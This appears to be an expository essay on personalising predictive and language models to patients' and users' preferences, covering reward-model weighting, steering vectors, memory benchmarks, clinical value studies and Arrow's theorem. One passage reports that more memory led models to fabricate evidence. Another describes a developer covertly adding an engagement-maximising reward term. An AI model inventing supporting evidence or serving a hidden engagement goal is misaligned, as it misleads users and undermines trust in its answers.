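Gans's main objection is that weighted training can change what the model learns. Engineers usually penalise complexity during training, which pulls predictions towards the middle. In extreme cases, the model may give quite different patients the same score. Suppose half the patients have a 5 per cent risk and half have 25 per cent, but the model gives them all 15 per cent. Patients with a 20 per cent threshold would then never have a biopsy, though half of them should. Those with a 10 per cent threshold would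 all have one, including the half who shouldn't, and their average gain would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. Adjusting the threshold afterwards can't help, because both groups have the same score.

He proves that, under certain conditions, a model trained without preferences serves every expected-utility decision about a yes-or-no outcome at least as well as one trained with them. Training without preferences means using a penalty that is lowest when the model reports the probability it has actually arrived at. The proof also requires that weighting the errors weakens the incentive to learn fine distinctions, and that one can rank the resulting models from more to less informative.

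Gans shows that, for the standard weighted penalty, the requirement about incentives holds only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 9 and 1 express the same priorities as weights of 1 and 1/9, but only the smaller pair meets this condition. Larger weights penalise mistakes more heavily relative to the effort of learning, so they may lead the model to learn more. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that weighted training always loses information. A simpler argument for keeping preferences out of training is that a hospital's thousands of patients can all use the same prediction with their own thresholds.

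This assumes that somebody applies the threshold correctly. Gans accepts that building preferences into the model can be better when people struggle to turn a probability into a decision, as many patients would, but software can do that step for them. The patient could fill in a questionnaire about missed cancers and needless procedures, much as an investor answers a financial adviser's questions about risk. The software would combine her answers with the prediction and still show her the probability. She should be able to override her usual preferences for a particular decision, and a patient with no view would need a sensible default. The software should also show how uncertain the prediction is. If the training data included few people like the patient, her risk might be anywhere from 8 to 22 per cent. That range includes both thresholds, so her values alone couldn't determine the decision.

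A language model is harder to handle this way because it writes whole answers that mix facts and priorities. Its developer has usually trained one set of priorities into it through RLHF. Gans regards this as another case of building preferences in, and argues that it helps when the objective is stable but makes the model less adaptable when users want different things. Developers have tried to restore that adaptability with adjustable reward models, changes to the model's internal calculations, and text in the prompt.

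### Several reward models with weights set by the user

A developer can ask raters to judge one quality at a time, such as which of two answers is more complete or which is plainer, and train a separate reward model on each set of judgments. The user then sets the weights. For a request *x* and a possible answer *y*, the total reward is

R(*x*, *y*) = w₁r₁(*x*, *y*) + w₂r₂(*x*, *y*) + … + wₙrₙ(*x*, *y*)

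where each r is one reward model's score and the weights add up to 1. Suppose Ruth and Colin both ask what treatment A involves. Ruth gives completeness a weight of 0.3 and plainness 0.7, while Colin chooses 0.8 and 0.2.

| Answer | Completeness | Plainness | Ruth's total | Colin's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with survival statistics | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Short, in everyday words | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

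Ruth gets the short answer and Colin the detailed one. The simplest way to use the totals is to have the model write several answers and return the one with the highest total, which multiplies the computation needed by the number of answers. Training a new model for every combination of weights would take far more computation. In 2023, Joel Jang and colleagues proposed merging the parameters of separately trained models instead, but that work predates today's assistants and is now mainly of historical interest.

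Adding the scores lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that this is often illegitimate, since a reassuring answer shouldn't win if it is false. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for accuracy, 0.4 for plainness and 0.2 for reassurance. A true answer with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 totals 0.64. A false but reassuring one with scores of 0.4, 1 and 1 totals 0.76 and wins. A minimum accuracy score above 0.4 would exclude it, much as Ruth's hard limit excluded any treatment that would not get her to the wedding.

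Zhou and colleagues want the system to work out which qualities are fixed requirements in a given situation before it compares totals. The principle is sound, but their paper is conceptual, and deciding which requirements apply is often hard. Even when the trade-offs are legitimate, a weighted sum depends on the range of scores each reward model gives. If completeness scores all fall between 0.4 and 0.6 while plainness scores run from 0 to 1, equal weights give plainness five times as much influence. Ruth also can't set a weight for a quality unless the developer has built a reward model for it, and no developer will have built one for weddings.

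The developer can also add its own term. Suppose it adds a score predicting how much longer the user will keep chatting, multiplied by 0.3. The score is 0.9 after the detailed answer and 0.1 after the short one. Ruth's totals become 0.75 for the detailed answer and 0.74 for the short one, so she now gets the detailed answer. Her controls still work as described, and she can't tell from them that the extra term exists.

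### Reward models with a learned user variable

Ruth may not want to set weights. A developer can instead collect comparisons from many people, record who made each one, and train a reward model that takes a description of the person, *u*, as an additional input. An ordinary reward model learns one set of scores for everybody. The probability that a user prefers one answer to another is given by the formula for discrete choice experiments, with a neural network's score R(*x*, *y*; *u*) replacing the total value of a list of attributes. During training, the developer adjusts the network and each person's *u* together until the predicted choices resemble the real ones. For a new user, the network stays fixed and the system estimates only her *u* from her choices. It can then use the scores to choose among drafts or to train a model to write suitable ones. Researchers were experimenting with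 this kind of personalised RLHF in 2024.

Sparse data is the main difficulty. Suppose 80 per cent of users like detailed answers and 20 per cent like short ones. Those who like short answers choose them 90 per cent of the time, and the others choose them 30 per cent of the time. If a new user picks a short answer, the chance that she likes short answers rises from 20 per cent to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

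so the system should still treat her as someone who probably wants detail. A second short choice raises the chance to 69 per cent. A user with common tastes gets suitable answers from the start, while one with unusual tastes has to correct the system repeatedly. Real preferences vary in many more ways than this, and five choices between two answers can distinguish at most 32 kinds of person.

The value of *u* can also become outdated. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) therefore attaches a time to it, and points out that a reward model using an old value will rank answers by preferences the person no longer has. Because *u* is usually a learned vector, Ruth could not read or correct it, just as she could not read or correct the vector in a recommendation system.

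### Steering a model's internal activations

For each word or piece of a word that a language model processes, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. Adding another list, called a steering vector, to the activations changes what the model writes without retraining it. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that derives such a vector from a user's past conversations.

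The inputs are conversations in which the user reacted to an answer, for example by asking for a shorter version or for the missing steps. The method records the activations for the model's initial reply and for a later reply that followed the feedback, and subtracts the first from the second. It then averages the differences over all the user's conversations:

*v* = (1/S) × Σ (*h*_after − *h*_initial)

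*S* is the number of conversations and *h* the activations. When the user asks something new, the system adds *αv* to the activations at one layer as the model writes, where *α* sets the strength.

Suppose the activations contained only two numbers, and the differences in two conversations were (0.4, −0.5) and (−0.4, −0.3). Their average is (0, −0.4). The changes in the first number cancel because they concerned the topics of those conversations, while the second number fell both times, perhaps because the user always wanted less jargon. With *α* at 0.05, the system would add (0, −0.02). The method needs no training beyond this averaging, and the new prompt doesn't need to include the old conversations.

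Wang and colleagues first tried steering on PrefEval, a benchmark from 2025. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) describes PrefEval as 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions on 20 everyday topics, with unrelated conversation inserted between the preference and the question. The model either picks one of four answers or writes its own. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, steering raised the share of correct picks from 78.4 to 83.6 per cent, and the share of written answers that followed the preference from 68.8 to 76.4 per cent. Slightly stronger steering did not improve the results further.

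In a fuller test, the researchers simulated 40 users from public LinkedIn profiles, held 60 conversations with each, and compared steered and unsteered answers on ten new topics per user. Another language model, given the user's profile, judged which answer that user would prefer. The best version of UPSHIFT raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess, from 1364 to 1605. By the usual formula, that gap means the steered answers would win about four comparisons in five. The larger Qwen3-32B improved by a similar amount.

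Much of this gain may have had little to do with individual preferences. In a check on five of the users, a user's own vector beat other users' vectors by only 32 to 105 points across the two models, equivalent to winning 55 to 65 per cent of comparisons. If other users' vectors worked nearly as well, the method was probably learning in part what most of the simulated users wanted, such as more explanation. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the user-specific direction, but judging by their figures, it seems to account for only part of them. The users and the judge were also language models, so the results do not show whether real people would prefer the steered answers.

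*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested vectors for 36 traits of writing style on two small open models. Bullet points and a formal tone were easy to produce, but rhyme and screenplay format were not, perhaps because they affect only some parts of a text. Many vectors worked on the short questions used to create them but much less well when the model had to write a summary or an email. Combining several vectors weakened each trait, and increasing their strength to compensate could make the text incoherent.

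A single vector also can't represent a conditional preference, such as wanting detail about survival but not about side effects. Engineers need access to the model's activations to use a vector, which rules out a closed model that the hospital reaches only through text. They may have to recompute every user's vector after a model update.

### Profiles and memory in the prompt

Putting information about the user in the prompt, along with the question, requires no access to the model's internals and no training for the individual. This information can be a profile Ruth wrote, her whole conversation history, a summary of that history, or a few passages that a search program retrieves because they resemble her question.

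Because the method is simple, it works with almost any model, and Ruth can read what the system has stored about her if the company lets her. But the model may overlook a preference, use an outdated one, apply one where it doesn't belong, or invent details to make an answer look personal. Benchmarks from the past year have measured all of these failures.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested whether models overlook preferences. They created 100 synthetic users with 1,300 preferences, which the users expressed in four ways, from direct statements to hints spread over several conversations. The total conversation history ranged from about 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. GPT-5's answers fitted the user's preferences less well as the history grew longer and the hints became subtler. The model also did worse when it had to extend a preference to a new subject, such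 as inferring that someone who buys eco-friendly cosmetics might want similar cleaning products.

Their checks also show that a benchmark can easily overstate a model's ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 56 per cent of four-option questions correctly without seeing any of the conversation, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. If a user dislikes gym routines, for example, the three wrong options may all be gym routines, which makes the correct one stand out. When the model had to judge whether a single suggestion suited the user, its score without the conversation was 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. High multiple-choice scores may therefore show only that a model can spot the option that differs from the rest.

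### When preferences change

Suppose Ruth's daughter moves her wedding forward, and Ruth later tells her assistant that the ceremony was lovely. Her profile still contains her statement that she wants to be at the wedding. A system that retrieves this statement and recommends treatment A has recalled her words correctly but is wrong about the treatment, because she prefers B now that the wedding is over.

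HorizonBench tests for this kind of mistake. Li and colleagues generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, about 163,000 tokens per user. Sometimes a life event changed some of a user's preferences, and the user mentioned the event without stating the new preferences. The benchmark has 4,245 multiple-choice questions, each with five options. Where a preference has changed, one of the wrong options matches the old preference.

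The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent correctly, and ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Li and colleagues made the questions hard by keeping only those that five models had got wrong without the history. When models were wrong, all 25 picked the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. Giving two of the newest models only the relevant conversations didn't help. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points, so they could use the new preference when told about it but often failed to infer it.

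Some of those failures may be reasonable caution. To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and had them rate their preferences before and after planned events. Only 17.5 per cent of the events were followed by large changes in several related preferences, so an assistant that kept to a person's old preferences after a typical event would usually be right. When unsure, it could ask the person, but multiple-choice questions don't allow that.

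The way a system stores its memories can affect how well it handles changing preferences. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which draws on records of real users' engagement, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 79.9 per cent on changing preferences with a written memory and 73.1 per cent with the full history. Agents that searched the history themselves, including one built on Claude Opus 4.8, scored about 65 per cent. They could find the old evidence but often failed to judge whether it still applied. Training may also help. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) reports that a model with only 4 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning aimed at inferring unstated preferences, outperformed GPT-5 at that task.

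Search results seem to work better when they are added to the full conversation history than when they replace it. Guo and colleagues added the five most relevant exchanges to the full conversation, which improved answers in very long conversations. Li and colleagues replaced the full conversation with retrieved passages, and every model they tested did worse. A search for "treatment" would find Ruth's old statement about the wedding but might miss her remark about the ceremony.

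### When a preference should be set aside

An assistant can also apply a preference where it isn't relevant. If Ruth asks for help comparing treatments for her sister, her own dislike of feeling ill shouldn't affect the answer, even if the system has recorded it accurately. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) presents 1,227 pairs of situations built around this problem. Within each pair, the stored preference and the user's request stay the same, but the preference should influence the answer in only one situation.

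In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asked what to order at a market. When the user's wristband had plenty of credit, Claude Opus 5 recommended hand-poured coffee. When the credit covered only coffee from the self-service urn, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. Yet it had correctly picked the cheaper coffee when given a list of replies to choose from.

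Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, each wrote appropriate answers to both situations in only 3.6 to 18.3 per cent of pairs. They used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 per cent of pairs. Stricter instructions reduced the mistakes when models chose from a list, but the models still tended to use the preference in both situations when they wrote their own answers.

The scoring is strict. A pair fails if the answer relies on the preference, even implicitly, where it shouldn't. Lu and colleagues also leave out answers that cover both possibilities ("this if you're alone, that if you have company"), which some users would find helpful. These choices affect the exact percentages, but they can't easily explain why the strongest current models so often recommend what the user likes when the situation calls for something else.

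More memory can also lead a model to make things up. *ProcessPrefBench* (2026) tests lasting preferences about how to do a piece of work, such as what evidence should support a claim. In one example, a user sets a standard in April for analysing a product, then asks about a different product six weeks later. Access to the earlier conversation helped three models apply such standards, and a summary was not reliably better than the full text. But both the summary and the full text led the models to fabricate evidence more often. In medicine, a model might learn that Ruth likes to see survival figures and supply some that no trial has reported. The next section covers separate tests of whether clinical models use a patient's stated values properly.

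### Data, cost and privacy

People can supply more data about some preferences than others. Someone who uses an assistant every day will soon have asked for shorter answers many times, and might complete UPSHIFT's 60 conversations in a month or two. A user variable or steering vector built from Ruth's everyday requests could adjust the tone of an explanation, but it would contain almost no information about how many months of life she would give up to avoid nausea. The system needs to ask her about that and store her answer explicitly.

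Long histories are expensive to use. In Guo and colleagues' tests with conversations of about 142,000 tokens, the model had to read roughly 147,000 tokens per question. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, that costs 29 cents per question, or $88 a month for someone who asks ten questions a day. Providers can reduce the cost by reusing work on text they have already processed, and PersonaMem-v2 describes a memory system that is 16 times more efficient. A steering vector adds very little to the cost of an answer, but it requires running the model on hardware that allows access to its activations.

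The methods also expose personal information in different ways. Putting Ruth's full history in the prompt gives the model's provider everything she has said, including irrelevant remarks about her family. A search program that selects a few passages sends the provider less, but the full history still has to be stored somewhere. A user variable or steering vector contains no readable sentences, but it is still personal data, and Ruth would find it harder to see what a company had learned about her.

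Information can leak through the answers, too. If Ruth asks her assistant to write to her employer about taking a Friday off, a model that uses everything in its memory might mention her cancer. Letting her delete the diagnosis from its memory would prevent this, but the assistant would then lack it when she asked about her treatment. A better design would keep her medical record separate and use it only when she asks about her health.

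## How clinical models respond to patients' values

Ruth's hospital could give a model her full record and still get the same recommendation as it would without the record. Bioethicists raised this worry before doctors had chatbots, when IBM was marketing Watson for Oncology, a program that suggested cancer treatments for doctors to review with their patients.

Rosalind McDougall argued in *Computer knows best?* (2019) that a program can't rank treatments without an assumption about what treatment is for. If that assumption is fixed and hidden, the program interferes with shared decision making, in which doctor and patient choose together according to the patient's goals. A program that ranked treatments by survival, for example, would put treatment A first for Ruth, Colin and everyone else with their illness. Medicine had spent decades moving away from "doctor knows best", and McDougall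 feared a new era of "computer knows best". She wanted such software to be "value-flexible", with recommendations based on each patient's treatment goals. This could even improve on an ordinary consultation, since the doctor would have to find out what Ruth wanted before the program could rank anything.

Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall had confused AI with machine learning, overlooked how far large datasets could personalise medicine, and blurred the line between giving advice and making a decision. The last point is the strongest, because Watson only advised and a doctor could ignore it. But a ranked list already contains a judgement about what counts as better, and a busy doctor may not look far below the top. More data doesn't remove that judgement. McDougall replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that she saw opportunities in these systems as well as risks.

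Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, repeat reports that Watson was trained on hypothetical patients, and that its recommendations came from a few experts in each type of cancer instead of from guidelines. They treat this as a safety problem. If the reports are correct, Watson's advice would also have reflected those experts' attitudes to survival and side effects.

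### An early test with triage

Patients' goals can be entered into a language model as ordinary text, so in principle the model is value-flexible without any special design. Experiments are needed to test whether its recommendations follow that text. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) reports an early experiment on triage, in which a doctor with one free appointment the next day must choose between two patients, such as a 58-year-old man with osteoporosis and high cholesterol and a 72-year-old man with poorly controlled diabetes. Kohane made this choice for 200 pairs of simulated patients, then had GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each make the same choices three times.

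He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.17 and 0.23. After he showed them his decisions on 100 other pairs, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.17 to 0.26, but Gemini's fell from 0.23 to 0.14 and Claude's from 0.17 to 0.05.

Kohane also gave Claude an easier task, in which the patients came from three groups of clearly different severity, and Claude agreed with him perfectly. When he changed his rule to put anyone with eye pain first, Claude's score dropped to 0.31 and stayed there even with examples of the new rule. Claude had scored perfectly before because its default priorities matched his.

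Kohane warns against ranking the models on this evidence. One doctor supplied all the correct answers, the scores varied a good deal between runs, and newer models have long since replaced all three. The models also had to work out the doctor's priorities from examples, which was difficult for language models in the kidney-allocation study described earlier. Stating a preference outright should make the task easier.

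### Telling a model what the patient wants

Basu stated patients' values outright. He took two cases from notes about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. He added to each case either a note that the patient had stated no preferences or one of twelve statements, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". The statements came in opposing pairs on six subjects: involvement in decisions, quality against length of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural remedies. Four models answered every version once, for a total of 104 trials.

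Each model wrote a recommendation and scored it from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu's sensitivity index is the change in that score, in either direction, divided by 4, the largest change the scale allows. If a model scored its advice 3 when the patient had stated no preference and 2 when the patient wanted the safest option, the index would be 1/4 = 0.25.

| Model | Score with no stated preference | Average change, in points | Sensitivity index | Moved in the expected direction |
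|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 statements |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |

In every trial that included patient values, the models reported acknowledging them. These reports are weak evidence, because the prompt included an instruction to take stated values into account and a true-or-false field for whether the model had done so.

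Basu describes the changes in score as 3 to 7 per cent of the maximum, which conflicts with his index. An average change of 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4 is 13 to 27 per cent. The smaller figures appear to come from dividing by 4 twice.

Even the correct figures are hard to judge, because nobody established how far the scores should have moved. The average includes four statements, on involvement in decisions and the burden of treatment, that Basu didn't expect to change how aggressive the advice was. Claude's and Gemini's scores also started at 2, so a patient who wanted gentler treatment could lower them by only one point. A model that responded perfectly would therefore still have an index well below 1.

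The direction of the changes is more informative. Basu expected eight of the statements to move the score in a particular direction. Across the four models, the score moved as expected in 25 of the 32 cases. His detailed figures imply that it didn't change in six of the other seven. Claude's score stayed the same for a patient who strongly preferred natural approaches, and Gemini's did for the patient who put quality of life first. Both scores were already 2, so the original advice may have suited these patients.

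The scores with no stated preference roughly measure each model's default values, and Basu intended them as data for the proposed value labels. GPT-5.2's advice looks the most aggressive, particularly in the heart case, where it rated its own advice 4. But no clinician checked the scores, so a 4 from GPT-5.2 and a 2 from Claude could describe similar treatment. DeepSeek-R1's strong result may not apply to the full model, because Basu ran it on a Mac workstation and so probably used a much smaller version.

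He then tried six changes to the prompt, using only GPT-5.2 and the heart case. Asking the model to score each treatment against the patient's values raised the number of statements it followed from four of eight to five, as did asking it to report its own defaults. Asking it to list the patient's values before making a recommendation slightly reduced its sensitivity. None of the differences was statistically significant. One change could not have worked, because it used a second prompt to generate criticism of the recommendation, and that criticism was never passed back to the first.

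This study is a pilot, with two cases and one run of each version. Basu plans a larger study with 20 to 30 cases, repeated runs, and clinicians who score the advice without knowing which model wrote it.

### Inferring values from choices

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) looked at which treatment a model chose instead of using self-reported scores. Its benchmark, VALUEPRISM, has 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. She may survive with serious disabilities, and her parents want intensive care to continue. The doctor must either continue it or take her off the ventilator and keep her comfortable. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, drawing on published ones, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed.

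Each option has tags for the four principles that doctors often use in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). A tag is +1 if the option promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 otherwise. For each principle, Δ is the first option's tag minus the second's. The researchers then find the weights *w* that best fit

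log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*_A Δ_A + *w*_B Δ_B + *w*_N Δ_N + *w*_J Δ_J

where *p* is how often the decision maker picks the first option. To turn the weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent, they make each share proportional to e^(*w*/0.262). They chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of simulated decision makers.

This conversion makes modest differences look large. Suppose one option promotes autonomy, the other promotes beneficence, and they are otherwise equal. If a doctor picks the autonomy option in 60 per cent of such cases, *w*_A − *w*_B = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Her share for autonomy is then e^(0.405/0.262) ≈ 4.7 times her share for beneficence.

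Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each case once. The table shows the physicians' pooled shares and those of four models.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
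| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

All twelve models gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did. GPT-5.2, Kimi K2, Grok 4 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro were outliers, with profiles further from the pooled physician profile than those of 95 per cent of individual physicians. These four gave autonomy between 6.1 and 12.8 per cent of the weight. Because the cases include what the patient or family wants, a low weight on autonomy largely means that a model is more likely to recommend something else.

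The gap between GPT-5.2 and the physicians is real but smaller than the figures of 6 and 44 make it look. Applying the formula in reverse shows that GPT-5.2 would pick the autonomy option in about 35 per cent of cases like the simple one above, and the physicians in about 53 per cent. The physicians also differed widely among themselves, with autonomy shares from 17 to 81 per cent.

The exact shares depend heavily on the tags. When eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, pairs of physicians agreed only 59 per cent of the time on average, and most disagreements were about whether a principle was relevant at all. With the new tags, only six of the twelve models kept the same top priority, and only two kept the same order for all four principles. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians changed much less, and GPT-5.2 was still among the furthest.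 The finding that GPT-5.2 chose differently from these physicians is therefore more reliable than the estimate that it gives autonomy a weight of 6 per cent.

The physicians on the panel were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, and may not represent American doctors, let alone patients. OpenAI partly funded the research, though the result was unfavourable to the company because its own model differed most from the panel.

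A software update from a hospital's supplier can also change the model's defaults, and therefore the advice a patient gets. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues ran the same cases on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its share for autonomy was 12 per cent, about double GPT-5.2's, and its usual recommendation differed in six of the 50 cases.

### The same answer every time

The models rarely varied their answers. Eleven of the 12 gave the same recommendation every time in at least half the cases, and the typical model gave at least nine matching answers out of ten in 82 per cent of cases. The physicians were far more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option received more than 70 per cent of their votes, yet the models' answers varied no more on those cases than on the others.

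Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, found similar consistency with 60 short dilemmas. Each of five models gave the same yes-or-no answer in all three runs for 85 to 100 per cent of cases, while different models agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time. The researchers had turned down the models' randomness, which makes identical answers more likely. Chandak and colleagues had left it fairly high, so the consistency they found is more striking.

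Giving the same patient the same advice is not a fault, and a doctor who saw a case ten times would probably repeat herself too. It becomes a concern when every clinic in a region uses the same model. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask for a second opinion, but in that region it may come from the same model as the first.

Chandak and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro change their decisions when a patient's values change. They rewrote the phrases in each case that expressed those values. Reversing the values, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other, changed 23 per cent of decisions. Rewording the phrases without altering their meaning changed fewer than 9 per cent, and repeating the original case changed 3 per cent.

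The models evidently responded to the content of the cases as well as the wording. But the 23 per cent figure doesn't measure how often they did what the patient wanted. Suppose a model recommends surgery to a patient who doesn't want it. If the researchers rewrite the case so that he does, the model should recommend surgery again, and the test records no change. A model that had followed his original wish by advising against surgery should usually switch. Reporting these two situations separately would show much more about how much patients' wishes affect the recommendations. Some of the reversed phrases also concerned harm or fairness, which patients don't get to decide alone.

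### Why a model can mention a value and not act on it

On average, the models' explanations for the VALUEPRISM cases covered 86 per cent of the principles at stake on the two sides. Human reviewers judged about one in seven of the automatic labels behind this figure to be unjustified, so it may be somewhat too high. Even so, when a model nearly always picks the same treatment, its explanations usually include reasons for the other one.

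One possible reason is that the patient's value affected the calculation, but not enough to change the recommendation. Suppose a model would recommend treatment A 95 per cent of the time to a patient who had said nothing, which is a log-odds of 2.9 in the formula above. If Ruth's dislike of side effects lowers the log-odds by 2, the model still recommends A 72 per cent of the time. That is a large effect, but most patients like her would receive the same treatment as before. Similarly, a rating in whole numbers from 1 to 5 can stay the same when the underlying score changes.

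The model's written reasons may also have little to do with how it reached its recommendation. A phrase like "given your wish to avoid side effects" fits almost any advice, including advice to accept the side effects and manage them with medication. A prompt that asks for the patient's values makes such a phrase more likely but doesn't necessarily change the recommendation. In one small example, Basu had GPT-5.2 list the values first, and it produced the list, but its scores moved slightly less.

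Sometimes the recommendation should stay the same when a patient's values change. If Ruth rated heavy side effects at 0.4 instead of 0.5, treatment B would still be right for her. A test that requires the advice to change whenever a stated value does would penalise a model for correctly keeping treatment B and reward one that overreacted.

### What a convincing test would measure

A better test would check where the recommendation changes. For Ruth's two treatments, it should change at the break-even rating of 0.5625. Researchers could describe patients with ratings from 0.3 to 1, in terms such as "would swap 24 months with heavy side effects for 12 healthy ones", and find the rating at which the model switches from B to A. Suppose a default bias towards longer survival makes it switch at 0.35. Its answers would mention every patient's values and be right for patients with the most extreme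 ratings, but it would recommend the wrong treatment to everyone between 0.35 and 0.5625, or 30 per cent of patients if their ratings were spread evenly.

Few real decisions have such a clear break-even point, so researchers would also need clinicians to judge which treatment suits each patient's stated goals, before seeing the model's answer. The researchers should also include statements that ought to make no difference, and versions in which the patient expresses the same wish vaguely, as patients often do. Each version would need several runs, because a single changed answer may be chance.

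Chandak and colleagues leave open whether anyone can steer a model to a different set of priorities on request. Their method could help test this if a researcher told a model that the patient puts avoiding harm first, ran all 50 cases again and checked whether the fitted weights moved that way. Even if they did, that wouldn't show that the model helps an individual patient. The most useful comparison would be with the choices patients make for themselves after a long conversation with a good doctor, which neither Basu nor Chandak and colleagues collected. A trial in a clinic could also record whether patients with different goals leave with different treatments, since a doctor may correct a model that ignores a patient's wishes or follow it without noticing.

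## Combining preferences across patients and users

Ruth and Colin disagree about how bad the side effects are, but neither patient's treatment affects the other's. The hospital can therefore give Ruth treatment B and Colin treatment A without deciding whose view should prevail. Most choices about the length or tone of a chatbot's answers can also be made separately for each user.

Patients' or users' preferences have to be combined when they share something. A ward has one set of visiting hours, a kidney can go to only one patient, and a developer that trains one model for everybody gives it one set of default values. A private choice can also affect other people. If Ruth takes antibiotics for a cough that would clear up without them, she slightly raises the chance that they will fail for somebody else. Economists call such effects externalities, and Korinek and Balwit use them to distinguish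 direct alignment from social alignment. Ideally, in their view, a system would weigh the welfare of everyone it affects. They concede that no real system can do this and settle for a partial ordering, which ranks only some outcomes for society.

### Votes that go round in a circle

Suppose Ruth, Colin and a third patient, Mina, advise a clinic that can afford one improvement: evening appointments, home visits or faster test results.

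| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Evenings | Visits | Results |
| Colin | Visits | Results | Evenings |
| Mina | Results | Evenings | Visits |

Two of the three patients prefer evenings to visits, two prefer visits to faster test results, and two prefer faster test results to evenings. Whatever the clinic picks, a majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. If the clinic holds two votes in a row, the option it saves for the second vote always wins. A manager who wants faster test results can get them by having the patients vote on evenings and visits first.

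In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions he wanted a procedure for combining rankings to meet:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle (social ordering).
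- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking agrees (weak Pareto).
- No single person's preferences always prevail (non-dictatorship).
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

No procedure meets all five conditions when at least two people rank at least three options. Majority voting fails the second condition. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, always produces a ranking but fails the last condition. Suppose three of five patients rank evenings first, visits second and results third, while the other two rank visits first, evenings second and results third. With two points for a first place and one for a second, evenings beat visits by 8 to 7. If the two patients then move results above evenings, visits win by 7 to 6, even though no patient has changed their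 order of evenings and visits.

Some political theorists conclude that the "will of the people" is an illusion. Others think that Arrow's conditions are too strict, and a clinic can often do without one of them. If the choice is whether visiting ends at 6, 8 or 10 o'clock, most patients will have a favourite time and like the others less the further they are from it. When everyone's preferences follow this pattern, majority votes among an odd number of patients can't go in a circle, and the middle patient's favourite wins.

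A procedure could also use more information than rankings contain. Ruth might be desperate for evening appointments while Colin barely cares, but Arrow's framework leaves out this difference. Arrow thought that even if each person's strength of preference could be measured, adding one person's utility to another's would make no sense.

### Adding utilities

John Harsanyi reached a more encouraging result in 1955. His theorem concerns a planner who ranks uncertain prospects for a group. It assumes that the planner's ranking and each person's ranking satisfy the axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that the planner respects unanimity, meaning that a prospect at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is better for someone. Under these assumptions, the planner must rank prospects by a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

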